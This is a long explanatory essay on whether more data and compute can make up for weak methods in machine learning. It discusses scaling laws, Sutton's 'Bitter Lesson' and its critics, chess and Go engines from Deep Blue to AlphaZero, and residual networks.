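# Whether data and compute alone can make up for weak ideas in AI research

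## What it would mean for data and compute to be enough

Since about 2012, most progress in artificial intelligence has come from machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Developers have given these programs more data and more compute, meaning the arithmetic operations used to train or run a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Researchers have also kept finding better methods. They disagree about how much each has contributed, and about whether more data and compute would be enough if the methods stayed as they are.

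For laboratories, this dispute is about how to spend money. A laboratory with another billion dollars can buy perhaps ten times the compute for its existing method, which is called scaling, or pay people to look for a better method. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love scaling because it is "a very low-risk way of investing your resources". Research is riskier, but Sutskever still doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. Forecasters face a similar choice between extending today's trend lines along the compute they expect and trying to allow for inventions not yet made.

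### The position and its strongest rival

One position is that methods that keep improving with scale tend to be simple, but that a good method must also be efficient and generalise, because many simple methods waste data and compute or fail on anything unlike their training examples. On this view, data and compute therefore cannot make up for a weak idea, meaning a method that needs far more of them than some alternative or never reaches the result at all.

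People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) attributes to DeepMind the belief that general AI would need the right algorithms, invented piece by piece like the parts of a mammalian brain, with each piece large and expensive. Someone who believes this has little reason to accept the claim about simplicity but may still agree that scale does not make up for bad algorithms. Others agree that efficiency is desirable but deny that the conclusion follows, since a wasteful method may simply cost more.

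Arguments that data and compute are not enough are common. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes sceptics who hold that scale cannot make up for "dumb" learning techniques. Beren Millidge's *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) is more favourable to scaling, and argues that most advances came from inventing new kinds of structure that could make use of more compute.

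Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made one of the strongest cases for the opposing view. In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he restated a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever new techniques matter little compared with about seven other things. These are the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training objective that can scale, and two conditions that keep the computation numerically stable. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that once researchers have a design that works fairly uniformly on any kind of input, a larger network trained on varied enough material will develop sophisticated behaviour, because that becomes the easiest way to do well on all of it.

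Amodei's list includes quantities, but choosing the objective, choosing the data and keeping training stable are decisions about method. A numerically unstable network fails his conditions at any size. So even on his optimistic view, many weak ideas are ruled out before scaling starts. The remaining dispute is whether, once those conditions hold, better methods can achieve anything that spending more on data and compute could not.

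### What training involves

These models are neural networks, mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. To train a language model, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually broadest stage, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A learning algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Pretraining repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

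Loss measures how badly the model predicts. For language, it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Researchers compute it on text held out from training, so that memorising does not help. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard approximation for training compute, which is six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens then takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

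*The Scaling Hypothesis* suggests why better guessing of the next token might produce something resembling intelligence. It sketches what a model learns as its loss, measured in bits per character, falls. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are frequent lowers it to about 5, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense. People score roughly 0.7. The remaining improvements barely lower the loss but matter a lot for meaning. For example, a model that always matched "he" and "she" to the right name would beat one that matched them at random by less than 0.02 bits per character.

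Reinforcement learning usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Sutskever explained to Patel that in the naive form, a model working on a long problem learns nothing until it proposes a final answer. A value function would let it learn sooner by estimating partway through how well an attempt is going, much as a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends.

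A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given skill. Models are much less sample-efficient than people, as Amodei conceded to Patel, since pretraining takes trillions of tokens and nobody reads trillions of words. He guessed that this probably does not matter. Models start from random parameters, while people start from brains that evolution has shaped, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and ordinary learning. Sutskever finds that explanation plausible for vision and movement but much less so for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

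Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from the training data, and a learner can master its training material yet generalise poorly. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers, the network design behind most modern language models, on computer-generated mathematics problems and then tested them on harder ones. Larger models did better. But models with equal scores on the ordinary problems did about equally well on the harder ones, whatever their size, so size gave no separate benefit for extrapolation. Those models were narrow by today's standards. Amodei would reply that models need broad data to generalise. He recalled that early language models generalised badly when trained on a narrow range of fiction, and began to generalise once OpenAI trained on a wide range of internet text.

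Inductive bias is the set of assumptions built into a method that favour some solutions before it has seen any data. Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, where physicists calculate the behaviour of particles on a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is nearly hopeless there but works once researchers build in the symmetries of the physics, meaning the changes that leave the answer the same. Without them, a network seems to need much more data and compute, perhaps "exponentially" more, though Cranmer marks that word with a question mark. This is a practitioner's impression without a measured curve to support it, but it shows what an advocate of better ideas has in mind.

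### Three ways for a method to be weak

For a single method, a short formula describes the returns to compute fairly well:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss and C is training compute, measured in multiples of a reference budget. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the method gets. The other term, the reducible loss, equals A at the reference budget and shrinks as compute grows, at a rate set by the scaling exponent a. Researchers fit E, A and a to the results of many training runs and call the resulting formula a scaling law. The formula assumes that fresh data keeps pace with compute and that developers divide each budget sensibly between parameters and tokens.

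When a is small, progress is expensive. This is the compute needed, as a multiple of the starting budget, to reduce the reducible loss:

| Cut in reducible loss | a = 0.05 | a = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2^20, about a million | 2^10, or 1,024 |
| 75% | 2^40, about a trillion | 2^20, about a million |

Values like 0.05 are realistic. Henighan and colleagues give a compute exponent of 0.048 for language and 0.19 for 8-by-8-pixel images, so halving the reducible loss takes nearly two million times the compute for language and about 38 times for the images. The language exponent looks smaller than it otherwise would because they could not estimate the irreducible loss for language and left E out of that fit.

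A method can be weak because its A is larger, in which case it needs a fixed multiple of its rival's compute at every scale. If A is k times as large, the multiple is k^(1/a), so small differences in loss turn into large differences in compute. With a = 0.05, a 2% larger A means 1.5 times the compute, and a 10% larger A means 6.7 times. Many real improvements lower A. One example is a better optimizer, the rule that turns prediction errors into changes in the parameters. Chen and colleagues cite a gain in compute efficiency of about 40%, across scales, from replacing the usual optimizer, AdamW, with a newer one called Muon.

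A smaller exponent is worse, because the multiple of compute needed to catch up grows with scale. Suppose two methods have the same irreducible loss and perform equally at a reference budget of C = 1, but one has half the other's exponent. The method with the smaller exponent needs C² compute to match the other at compute C. It needs a million times the reference budget to match the other at a thousand times, and a trillion times to match it at a million times.

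The best-documented case compares the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory, with the Transformer, in which each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the Transformer's compute to reach one level of loss and 29 times to reach a lower one. They call this ratio a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. They estimate a ratio of about 77 at the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, but this is an extrapolation because their largest models had under 30 million parameters.

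Chen and colleagues tried to show that a change of architecture can improve the scaling exponent, which researchers have long thought rarely happens. They started training a shallow network and deepened it partway through by copying its middle layers. An ordinary Transformer needed 1.30 times the compute to match it at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 times at 10^20. They repeated the comparison on a second dataset, then trained one model at eight times the largest budget in the fit, and its loss was slightly better than predicted. They also project that an ordinary Transformer would need 2.7 times the compute at 10^25 FLOP, but that is about 8,000 times the budget of the model they used to check the fit, so the projection deserves correspondingly less trust.

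The remaining weakness is a higher irreducible loss, E, which more compute cannot lower. Part of any irreducible loss comes from randomness in the data, since nobody can predict every word of a stranger's letter. Henighan and colleagues read E as an estimate of this randomness, assuming that a large enough Transformer could model the data exactly. A method that cannot do so has an additional loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) argues that the loss of a model that sees only the previous n tokens can at best approach the uncertainty left once those tokens are known, and that this uncertainty never rises, and generally falls, as n grows. If a pronoun depends on a name fifty tokens back, a model limited to five tokens has to guess, however large its budget.

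A method with a higher floor can look better over a wide range of compute. Take two hypothetical methods, both with a = 0.10. The first has E = 1.0 and A = 2.0, and the second has E = 1.5 and A = 1.2. At the reference budget, the first has a loss of 3.0 and the second 2.7. The second stays ahead until compute has grown about 110-fold. At a million times the reference budget, the first method's loss is about 1.5, which is roughly the second method's floor, while the second method's loss is still 1.8. A laboratory that compared them only at small scale would choose the second method and end up with a higher loss at large scale.

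### What "cannot" might mean

The claim that data and compute cannot overcome a weak idea has at least three readings, and people on both sides slide between them.

Saying that data and compute are not enough may mean that no amount of them would bring a method to the target loss. The formula supports this only for a method whose floor is above the target. With a floor below the target and any positive exponent, the loss eventually reaches the target as data and compute grow.

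The claim that data and compute are not enough may mean that no one could ever afford the amount needed, or that too little data exists. It would be true in this sense if weak ideas needed a growing multiple of the data and compute that better ideas need, or a fixed multiple that was large enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis* lists reasons its author once had for doubting that pretraining would work, and they mix this reading with the stronger one, that no amount would be enough: the task might require more text than exists, the models might have to grow by a hundred orders of magnitude, or they might level off at poor performance.

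In the mildest sense, data and compute are enough if a weak method reaches the same results as a better one, but later. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute behind notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a method that always needs four times as much compute as a better one is about a year behind, and one that needs 77 times as much is about three years behind. A method with half the scaling exponent takes twice as long to reach any given loss, counting from the point where the two were equal, so a result due in five years arrives in ten. These delays assume that compute keeps growing. A millionfold increase would take almost ten years at that pace, and money, electricity or text may run out first, leaving the weaker method unable to reach the result.

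Sutskever told Patel that training without a value function can achieve anything that training with one can, only more slowly, which suggests that more compute could make up for lacking one. He did not say the same of generalisation, which he called the most fundamental problem and in which models do dramatically worse than people.

Two essays from 2020 seem to contradict each other on whether data and compute can make up for a weaker architecture. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that even recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, would probably have worked in place of Transformers, whose advantage was mostly efficiency. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* argues that basic recurrent networks "fail miserably" beside Transformers even with substantially more compute and data. Later measurements by Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with both. Their LSTMs kept improving, which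 supports the first essay if the question is whether scaling could ever be enough. But the LSTMs also fell further behind as compute budgets grew, which supports the second if the question is whether a practical amount of compute would be enough. The LSTM's loss might still level off at a higher value than the Transformer's, and the measurements can't rule this out because the fits subtracted the same irreducible loss from both designs.

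The formula does let a laboratory with a billion dollars compare buying compute with paying for research into better methods. At a = 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the reducible loss by about 11%. A method with a compute-equivalent gain of ten lowers it by the same amount, and does so in every later run. Such a method is hard to recognise, however. Patel asked Sutskever how a small company with fifty ideas would know which was the next Transformer without the compute of its larger rivals. Sutskever answered that proving an idea does not take the largest scale, and noted that no experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 processors. That is a fair point about the past, but an advantage in the exponent is smallest in small-scale tests. Careless tuning can also hide it. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their new designs with the ordinary Transformer's settings,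 its improvement in the exponent disappeared. Looking for better methods also takes a good deal of compute.

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on whether past improvements brought fixed multiples or multiples that grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers both cases. If most new methods bring fixed multiples, methods can keep improving at the old rate even when compute stops growing. If most bring growing multiples, part of the past progress came from older methods becoming more useful as compute grew, so past rates overstate how fast methods would improve with fixed compute. Forethought adds that in the second case, past rates could also understate progress if compute keeps growing, because more compute may make possible improvements unlike any found so far.

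A forecaster also has to predict abilities from loss, which the formula does not do. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss falls as a power of compute, from a strong one, that new abilities appear as loss falls. They consider the weak version easy to test and uninteresting by itself. The strong version matters more, but in their view nobody can refute it until its supporters say in advance which abilities will appear and when.

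## Chess, Go, speech and vision up to 2019, and Sutton's lesson from them

Abilities are hard to predict from loss, but researchers can measure the strength of board-game programs directly by having them play each other. They can also run a new chess program on an old computer, or an old program on a new one, to separate the effect of better methods from that of faster machines. This makes games a good test of the best-known argument about compute in AI, a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

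### Sutton's argument

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use compute are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. Sutton's argument starts from the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this trend as a generalisation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. A researcher with a project of a few years tends to treat the available compute as fixed, which makes adding human knowledge of the problem one of the only ways to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, far more compute becomes available, and researchers whose methods can use it have the advantage.

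Sutton gives four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, and Sutton says all of it proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale, along with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, some entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. They lost to statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of an unseen sequence of states. In computer vision, deep networks replaced earlier programs that looked for edges, cylinder-like shapes or SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an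 image.

Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers first build knowledge into their programs. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back progress because it complicates the method. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales computation through search and learning. More compute lets a search consider more possibilities, and lets a learner use more examples and a larger network. A faster machine applies a chess master's rule sooner but doesn't improve the rule.

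Sutton favors general methods that improve with more compute, but he doesn't claim that more compute is enough. In the formula for loss, his hand-built program starts ahead, but its loss either falls slowly as compute grows (a small exponent) or levels off at a high value (a high floor), so a general method overtakes it. Somebody has to invent that general method first, and Sutton says the breakthrough in speech needed both massive computation and a way to use it well.

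In Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton recalled that AI researchers used to call search and learning "weak methods", because they relied on general principles, and called knowledge-rich programs strong. He thinks the weak methods have "totally won". A weak method in this sense is not necessarily a weak idea, and search and learning were not weak ideas at the scale where they won.

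Sutton's advice against building in simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries seems to conflict with one of his own examples. He says that modern vision networks keep only convolution and certain invariances, but convolution is itself a simple way of thinking about space. The network applies the same small filter at every position in the image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what an eye looks like in each corner.

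The essay also contains no measurements. In speech and vision, data, compute and methods all changed together, so the history alone cannot show how much each contributed. Wikipedia's article *Bitter lesson* mentions a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading vision conference, which found that the field had adhered strongly to Sutton's principles. The study is evidence of what researchers published, but only indirect evidence of what made their programs better.

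### Deep Blue

A chess program looks ahead by building a tree of its possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. It usually cannot follow the tree to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth, scores each position there with an evaluation function, and works backwards, assuming both sides choose their best moves. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, cites an estimate that looking one level deeper requires a machine six times as fast.

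Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, had 480 special-purpose chess chips. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, report that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the 1997 match, and up to 330 million. Its predecessor Deep Thought examined about 700,000 a second in the late 1980s. This increase in speed fits Sutton's account well. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, recalls that one of the original goals of Deep Thought was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran perhaps a thousand times faster.

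Deep Blue's designers improved its evaluation of positions as well as its speed. An earlier version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996. For the rematch, the designers more than doubled the number of chips and rebuilt the evaluation function, increasing its features from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Some of the new features addressed specific faults seen against Kasparov or in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. Campbell and colleagues had decided that the machine already searched well enough, and they spent "the vast majority" of their time between the matches on the new evaluation. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5.

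Speed and chess knowledge increased together, so we cannot tell from the result which of them made the difference. The designers also gave up about two levels of uniform depth to follow forcing sequences further, so the search was not plain brute force. Massive search was certainly the foundation, but the machine also had 8,000 hand-designed features, which makes it a poor example for the view that human knowledge gets in the way.

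### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Go suits Sutton's argument better. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. It first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing itself. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play.

AlphaZero, introduced later the same year in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), dropped most of the features specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value, and the earlier programs had used this to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) lack this symmetry. It also used the same search settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random exploration, whereas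 AlphaGo Zero's settings had been tuned for Go. AlphaGo Zero generated its training games with the best version so far, and replaced that version only when a new one won 55% of the games between them, while AlphaZero continually updated a single network. People still supplied the rules, a network whose layout matched the grid of the board, and details such as the maximum length of a game.

The network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then runs 800 simulated lines of play for each move during training, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that it has not yet explored much. The search ends with its own move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's first guess. When the game is over, its result z is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training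 adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the last term discourages large parameters. Training improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on 64 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and used 5,000 older ones to generate the training games. Within four hours AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a champion chess engine with a hand-built evaluation function. After nine hours and 44 million games, it played Stockfish 100 times, winning 28 games and drawing 72. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero's play also improved faster than Stockfish's with extra thinking time.

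General methods had done badly at chess before this. Silver and colleagues note that programs using traditional Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than those using alpha-beta search, the classical method of looking ahead, which skips moves that cannot affect the choice. Alpha-beta programs with neural networks had also been weaker than those with fast, handwritten evaluation. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because networks sometimes make large errors in evaluating a position. Alpha-beta search judges a move by the single best line it finds, so the largest error can decide the move, while Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors tend to cancel. If this explanation is right, combining neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search mattered as much as the compute. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense just a scaled-up TD-Gammon, an earlier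 backgammon program that learned by reinforcement, but even he credited it with an innovation in search.

### Was the simpler method also more efficient?

Positions per second are a poor measure of compute. AlphaZero puts every position through a deep network, while Stockfish adds up weighted features, which takes far less arithmetic. The two also ran on different hardware, AlphaZero on four TPUs and Stockfish on 64 processor threads. Training AlphaZero took 5,000 chips for nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours, enough to run a four-chip playing machine for about fifteen months. AlphaZero was also not sample-efficient. It trained on 44 million games, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years.

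Experiments with old hardware give a better idea of efficiency. They measure playing strength in Elo ratings, where a player rated 200 points above another can expect to score about 76%. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8 could examine, to imitate slower machines. He estimated that it would have reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 on a 486 desktop computer from 1994, three years before Deep Blue's victory. His re-run, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), used benchmarks of Stockfish itself on old processors and moved the date to 1997. Programs running on the PCs of their own day reached that level only around 2006. Hippke estimates that the better software matched the gain from about ten years of hardware progress, or from 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

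A comparison with Deep Blue itself gives a much larger figure. At 126 million positions a second and three minutes a move, Deep Blue examined about 23 billion positions per move. In Hippke's re-run, Stockfish 8 reached roughly Deep Blue's level by examining around 100,000 per move, so Deep Blue examined some 200,000 times as many. The comparison is crude, because ratings from games between engines need not match human ratings, and two programs may do very different amounts of work on each position.

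The re-run also shows how quickly the returns to compute fall in chess. A sixteenfold cut from 17.5 million positions per move lowered Stockfish's rating by 97 points, while the same cut from 68,000 lowered it by about 900. The advantage of modern software shrank on the oldest computers, where no method can do very much. Better chess methods seem to have multiplied the effect of compute by a factor that grows with the amount of compute, much as the Transformer did over the LSTM.

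Neural engines need powerful hardware even more. Hippke tested Leela Chess Zero, an engine in the style of AlphaZero, and found that it reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 1990s Pentium under tournament conditions, while Stockfish 8 needed only about half the compute for the same rating. The method with less built-in chess knowledge was therefore less efficient on a small computer, even before counting the compute used to train it. It performed well on hardware that could run large networks quickly. Stockfish later added a neural network evaluation in version 12 but kept its fast alpha-beta search.

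In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster in those years. That speedup closed 30% to 50% of the gap in playing strength, depending on the ratings used, and better software accounted for the other 50% to 70%. The test used fast games of thirty seconds or less, and the split might differ in slower ones.

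Some of that software progress is adaptation to bigger computers, because programmers tune an engine for the machines of its day. To measure this, Paul Christiano proposed two matches in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). One would measure how little of the old hardware a new engine needs to beat the old engine, and the other how much of the new hardware the old engine needs to beat the new one. In his hypothetical example, the new engine wins with a hundredth of the old hardware, but the old engine needs 10,000 times the new hardware. Running only one match could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the rate of software progress.

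Grace had found a similar split in historical ratings. Chess programs improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs by about one stone a year over three, where a stone is one extra move given to the weaker player at the start. Hardware plausibly accounts for half of the improvement in each game. The data are noisy. For example, a Swedish rating list moved to faster computers at about the time it added a much stronger program, and both changes raised its ratings. Across the six fields in Grace's report, which include factoring and physics simulation, better algorithms usually contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

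This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's statement that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". Part of Stockfish's efficiency comes from the sort of knowledge he warns against, such as rules for abandoning a line of play based on the values of captured pieces. The plateau he describes is also hard to find, since Grace's records show that knowledge-heavy chess programs improved fairly smoothly from the 1960s until about 2008. But Sutton is right about how the contest ended in 2017, when a program that had learned chess from the rules alone beat one that experts had refined for decades.

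### The replies of 2019

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection was that human design had moved to other parts of the process. People designed convolution, and making a network learn the same thing from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the architecture and training procedure, and assemble and label the data. Brooks gave the example of a vision network for driving that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People know that stop signs are red and perceive colours as stable in changing light, but tens of millions of images had not taught the network to do so. Brooks argued that collecting enough images to teach it would be another way of building in the knowledge.

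Sutton's essay is compatible with much of Brooks's argument, because Sutton accepts convolution and wants people to build methods that can discover things. AlphaZero's designers did plenty of work, but they did it once for three games, whereas a list of chess features is useless for Go. Brooks shows that ideas are still necessary, but not that detailed knowledge of one task is the best use of them. His point about labels now holds up less well than his point about data, since language models learn from unlabelled text, although people did write that text.

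Brooks also thought Sutton had ignored the money and energy that computation requires. Training was already becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments. Self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain. Moore's law was also slowing, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was going from one year to twenty.

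Sutton could answer that his premise concerns the price of computation in general, which specialised chips can lower even when ordinary processors stop improving. The compute behind notable AI models has kept growing fast, but some of that growth comes from larger budgets. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) found that in five fields, including chess and Go, designers had paid to increase computing power faster than the hardware improved. Budgets cannot outgrow the economy forever, and Sutton's premise does not cover what happens once their growth slows.

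Max Welling, a machine learning professor at the University of Amsterdam who also worked at Qualcomm, replied in an essay, "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" He argued that people need models, meaning assumptions about how the data arise, outside the range of the data. A flexible curve fitted to one month of a planet's positions will predict them well within that month and badly a year later, while Newton's laws work for both. Welling's own research follows this approach. The podcast TWIML's introduction to a May 2019 interview with him mentions his work on gauge equivariant networks, which have symmetries built in.

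Go and chess largely hide this problem. AlphaZero had the exact rules, so it could generate as many games as it needed and train on the kinds of positions it would later meet, whereas a self-driving car has no perfect simulator of the street.

Sutton could reply that an agent which acts can gather new data wherever its predictions fail, so the range of its data is not fixed, and it can learn the model for itself. The agent he described to Patel has a way of choosing actions, a value function, a representation of its current situation, and a model of the effects of its actions, which it learns by acting and observing the results. This is a good answer where mistakes do little harm. But a self-driving car cannot be allowed to crash thousands of times to learn about crashes, so a hand-built model may be worth using there despite its limitations.

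### Sutton on large language models

Many people use *The Bitter Lesson* to justify scaling up language models. When Patel raised this with Sutton in 2025, Sutton agreed that such models are a way of using massive computation, but said they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects them to reach the limits of the available text and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, which would make them another example of the lesson, like the hand-built chess programs.

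Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, makes the related argument that language models work because of the scale of human data, not just computation. Rogers recalls the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek's remark that his recogniser improved every time he fired a linguist. Language models don't need linguists either, but they depend on an enormous amount of text written by other people.

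Patel suggested that a language model could supply a reasonable starting point and then learn from experience. Sutton accepted that this was possible in principle, but said that in practice starting from human knowledge has "always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers become psychologically committed to it. AlphaGo is a counterexample to at least part of this. It started from human games and beat the world's best players, and the same laboratory removed the human games within two years. Laboratories have also taken the approach Patel suggested, using reinforcement learning after pretraining, and he pointed out that it had already produced gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

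Patel has since defended human data by comparing it to fossil fuels. In a passage quoted on StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* page, he argues that a civilisation was not on a dead-end track just because its fuel could run out. This seems right, since a method can depend on a limited resource and still be the quickest way to its successor, but it does not help a laboratory decide when to switch.

Sutton called his lesson an empirical observation about seventy years of history, which need not apply to the next seventy. On generalisation, he sounded closer to his critics of 2019 than to people who expect scale to be enough. He said that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, will find a solution to the problems in the training data, but nothing in it favours a solution that carries over well to new cases. In his view, when networks do generalise well, researchers have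 kept changing things until they did.

Patel objected that models had progressed from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what was in such models' training data, and that if a class of problems has only one kind of solution, finding it does not count as generalisation. Most people use a broader definition, under which a program that has found the one correct method of addition does generalise, because it can also add numbers it was not trained on.

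## The inventions that let larger networks learn, 2012–2020

Sutton assumed that gradient descent will find a solution to the problems in the training data. In the early 2010s, it often failed to do even that in networks that were deep enough. This helps explain why the field did not enlarge its networks earlier. Researchers could easily try a somewhat larger network, but it was often no better and sometimes worse.

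Extra size helps only when several things work together, and a failure in any one of them can cancel the benefit. The training objective must keep rewarding a model for capturing more of the data, and the data must contain enough patterns for a larger model to learn. The architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections) must let a usable training signal reach all the parameters, and the optimizer must use that signal to improve the model. The hardware and software must also be able to run training at the intended size.

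### Deeper networks that learned less

A network learns from the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each parameter would raise or lower the loss. The training program computes the gradient backwards from the output, multiplying by another factor at every layer, so in a deep network it can shrink almost to nothing, or explode, before it reaches the early layers. By 2015, researchers had largely solved this with better starting values for the parameters and batch normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a standard range. These changes let networks with tens of layers at least begin to learn.

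He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, then compared convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. These are the shares of new images that each network misclassified:

| | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual network | 27.88% | 25.03% |

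The plain 34-layer network did twice as much arithmetic per image as the 18-layer one and made more mistakes. Its error was also higher on the training images throughout training, so it had not merely memorised them. This is strange, because a 34-layer network can always match an 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. Gradient descent did not find this solution or anything as good, even with three times as many training steps.

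He and colleagues' remedy was to add each block's input back to its output:

y = x + F(x)

Here x is the input to a block of two or three layers, and F(x) is what those layers compute. If the block works best by passing x through unchanged, training only has to push F towards zero, which is easier than learning to copy x through several layers. The added connection, called a residual or skip connection, has no parameters and adds almost no arithmetic, so the two rows of the table compare networks of equal size. With this connection, going from 18 to 34 layers lowered the error by almost three percentage points. A 152-layer version reached an error of 21.43%, using less arithmetic per image than VGG-16, an earlier 16-layer network with an error of 28.07%.

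In a follow-up, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, explained why this works. When blocks are stacked, the output of a late block equals the output of an early block plus the sum of all the corrections in between. The gradient at the early block is then

g_early = g_late · (1 + D)

where D is the derivative of those corrections. The 1 carries the late gradient straight back to the early block, whatever the layers between them do. In a plain network there is only a long product of factors.

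Kaiming He and colleagues tested the explanation by interfering with the shortcuts in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. The network has 54 blocks, so halving the signal on every shortcut multiplies the direct path by 0.5^54, which is less than 10^−16. With this change, the network failed to learn properly. When they halved the corrections as well, it learned, but its error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network.

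Shrinking gradients cannot fully explain why deep plain networks were hard to train, however, because the gradients in the original plain networks were not unusually small. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) proposed that depth makes gradients inconsistent from one input to another. They proved, for a simplified plain network before training, that the correlation between the gradients for two typical inputs halves with every layer. After 50 layers it is about 10^−15, so the change that would help with one image is practically unrelated to the change that would help with another. With residual connections and batch normalisation, the correlation falls only as one over the square root of the depth, to about 0.14 after 50 layers.

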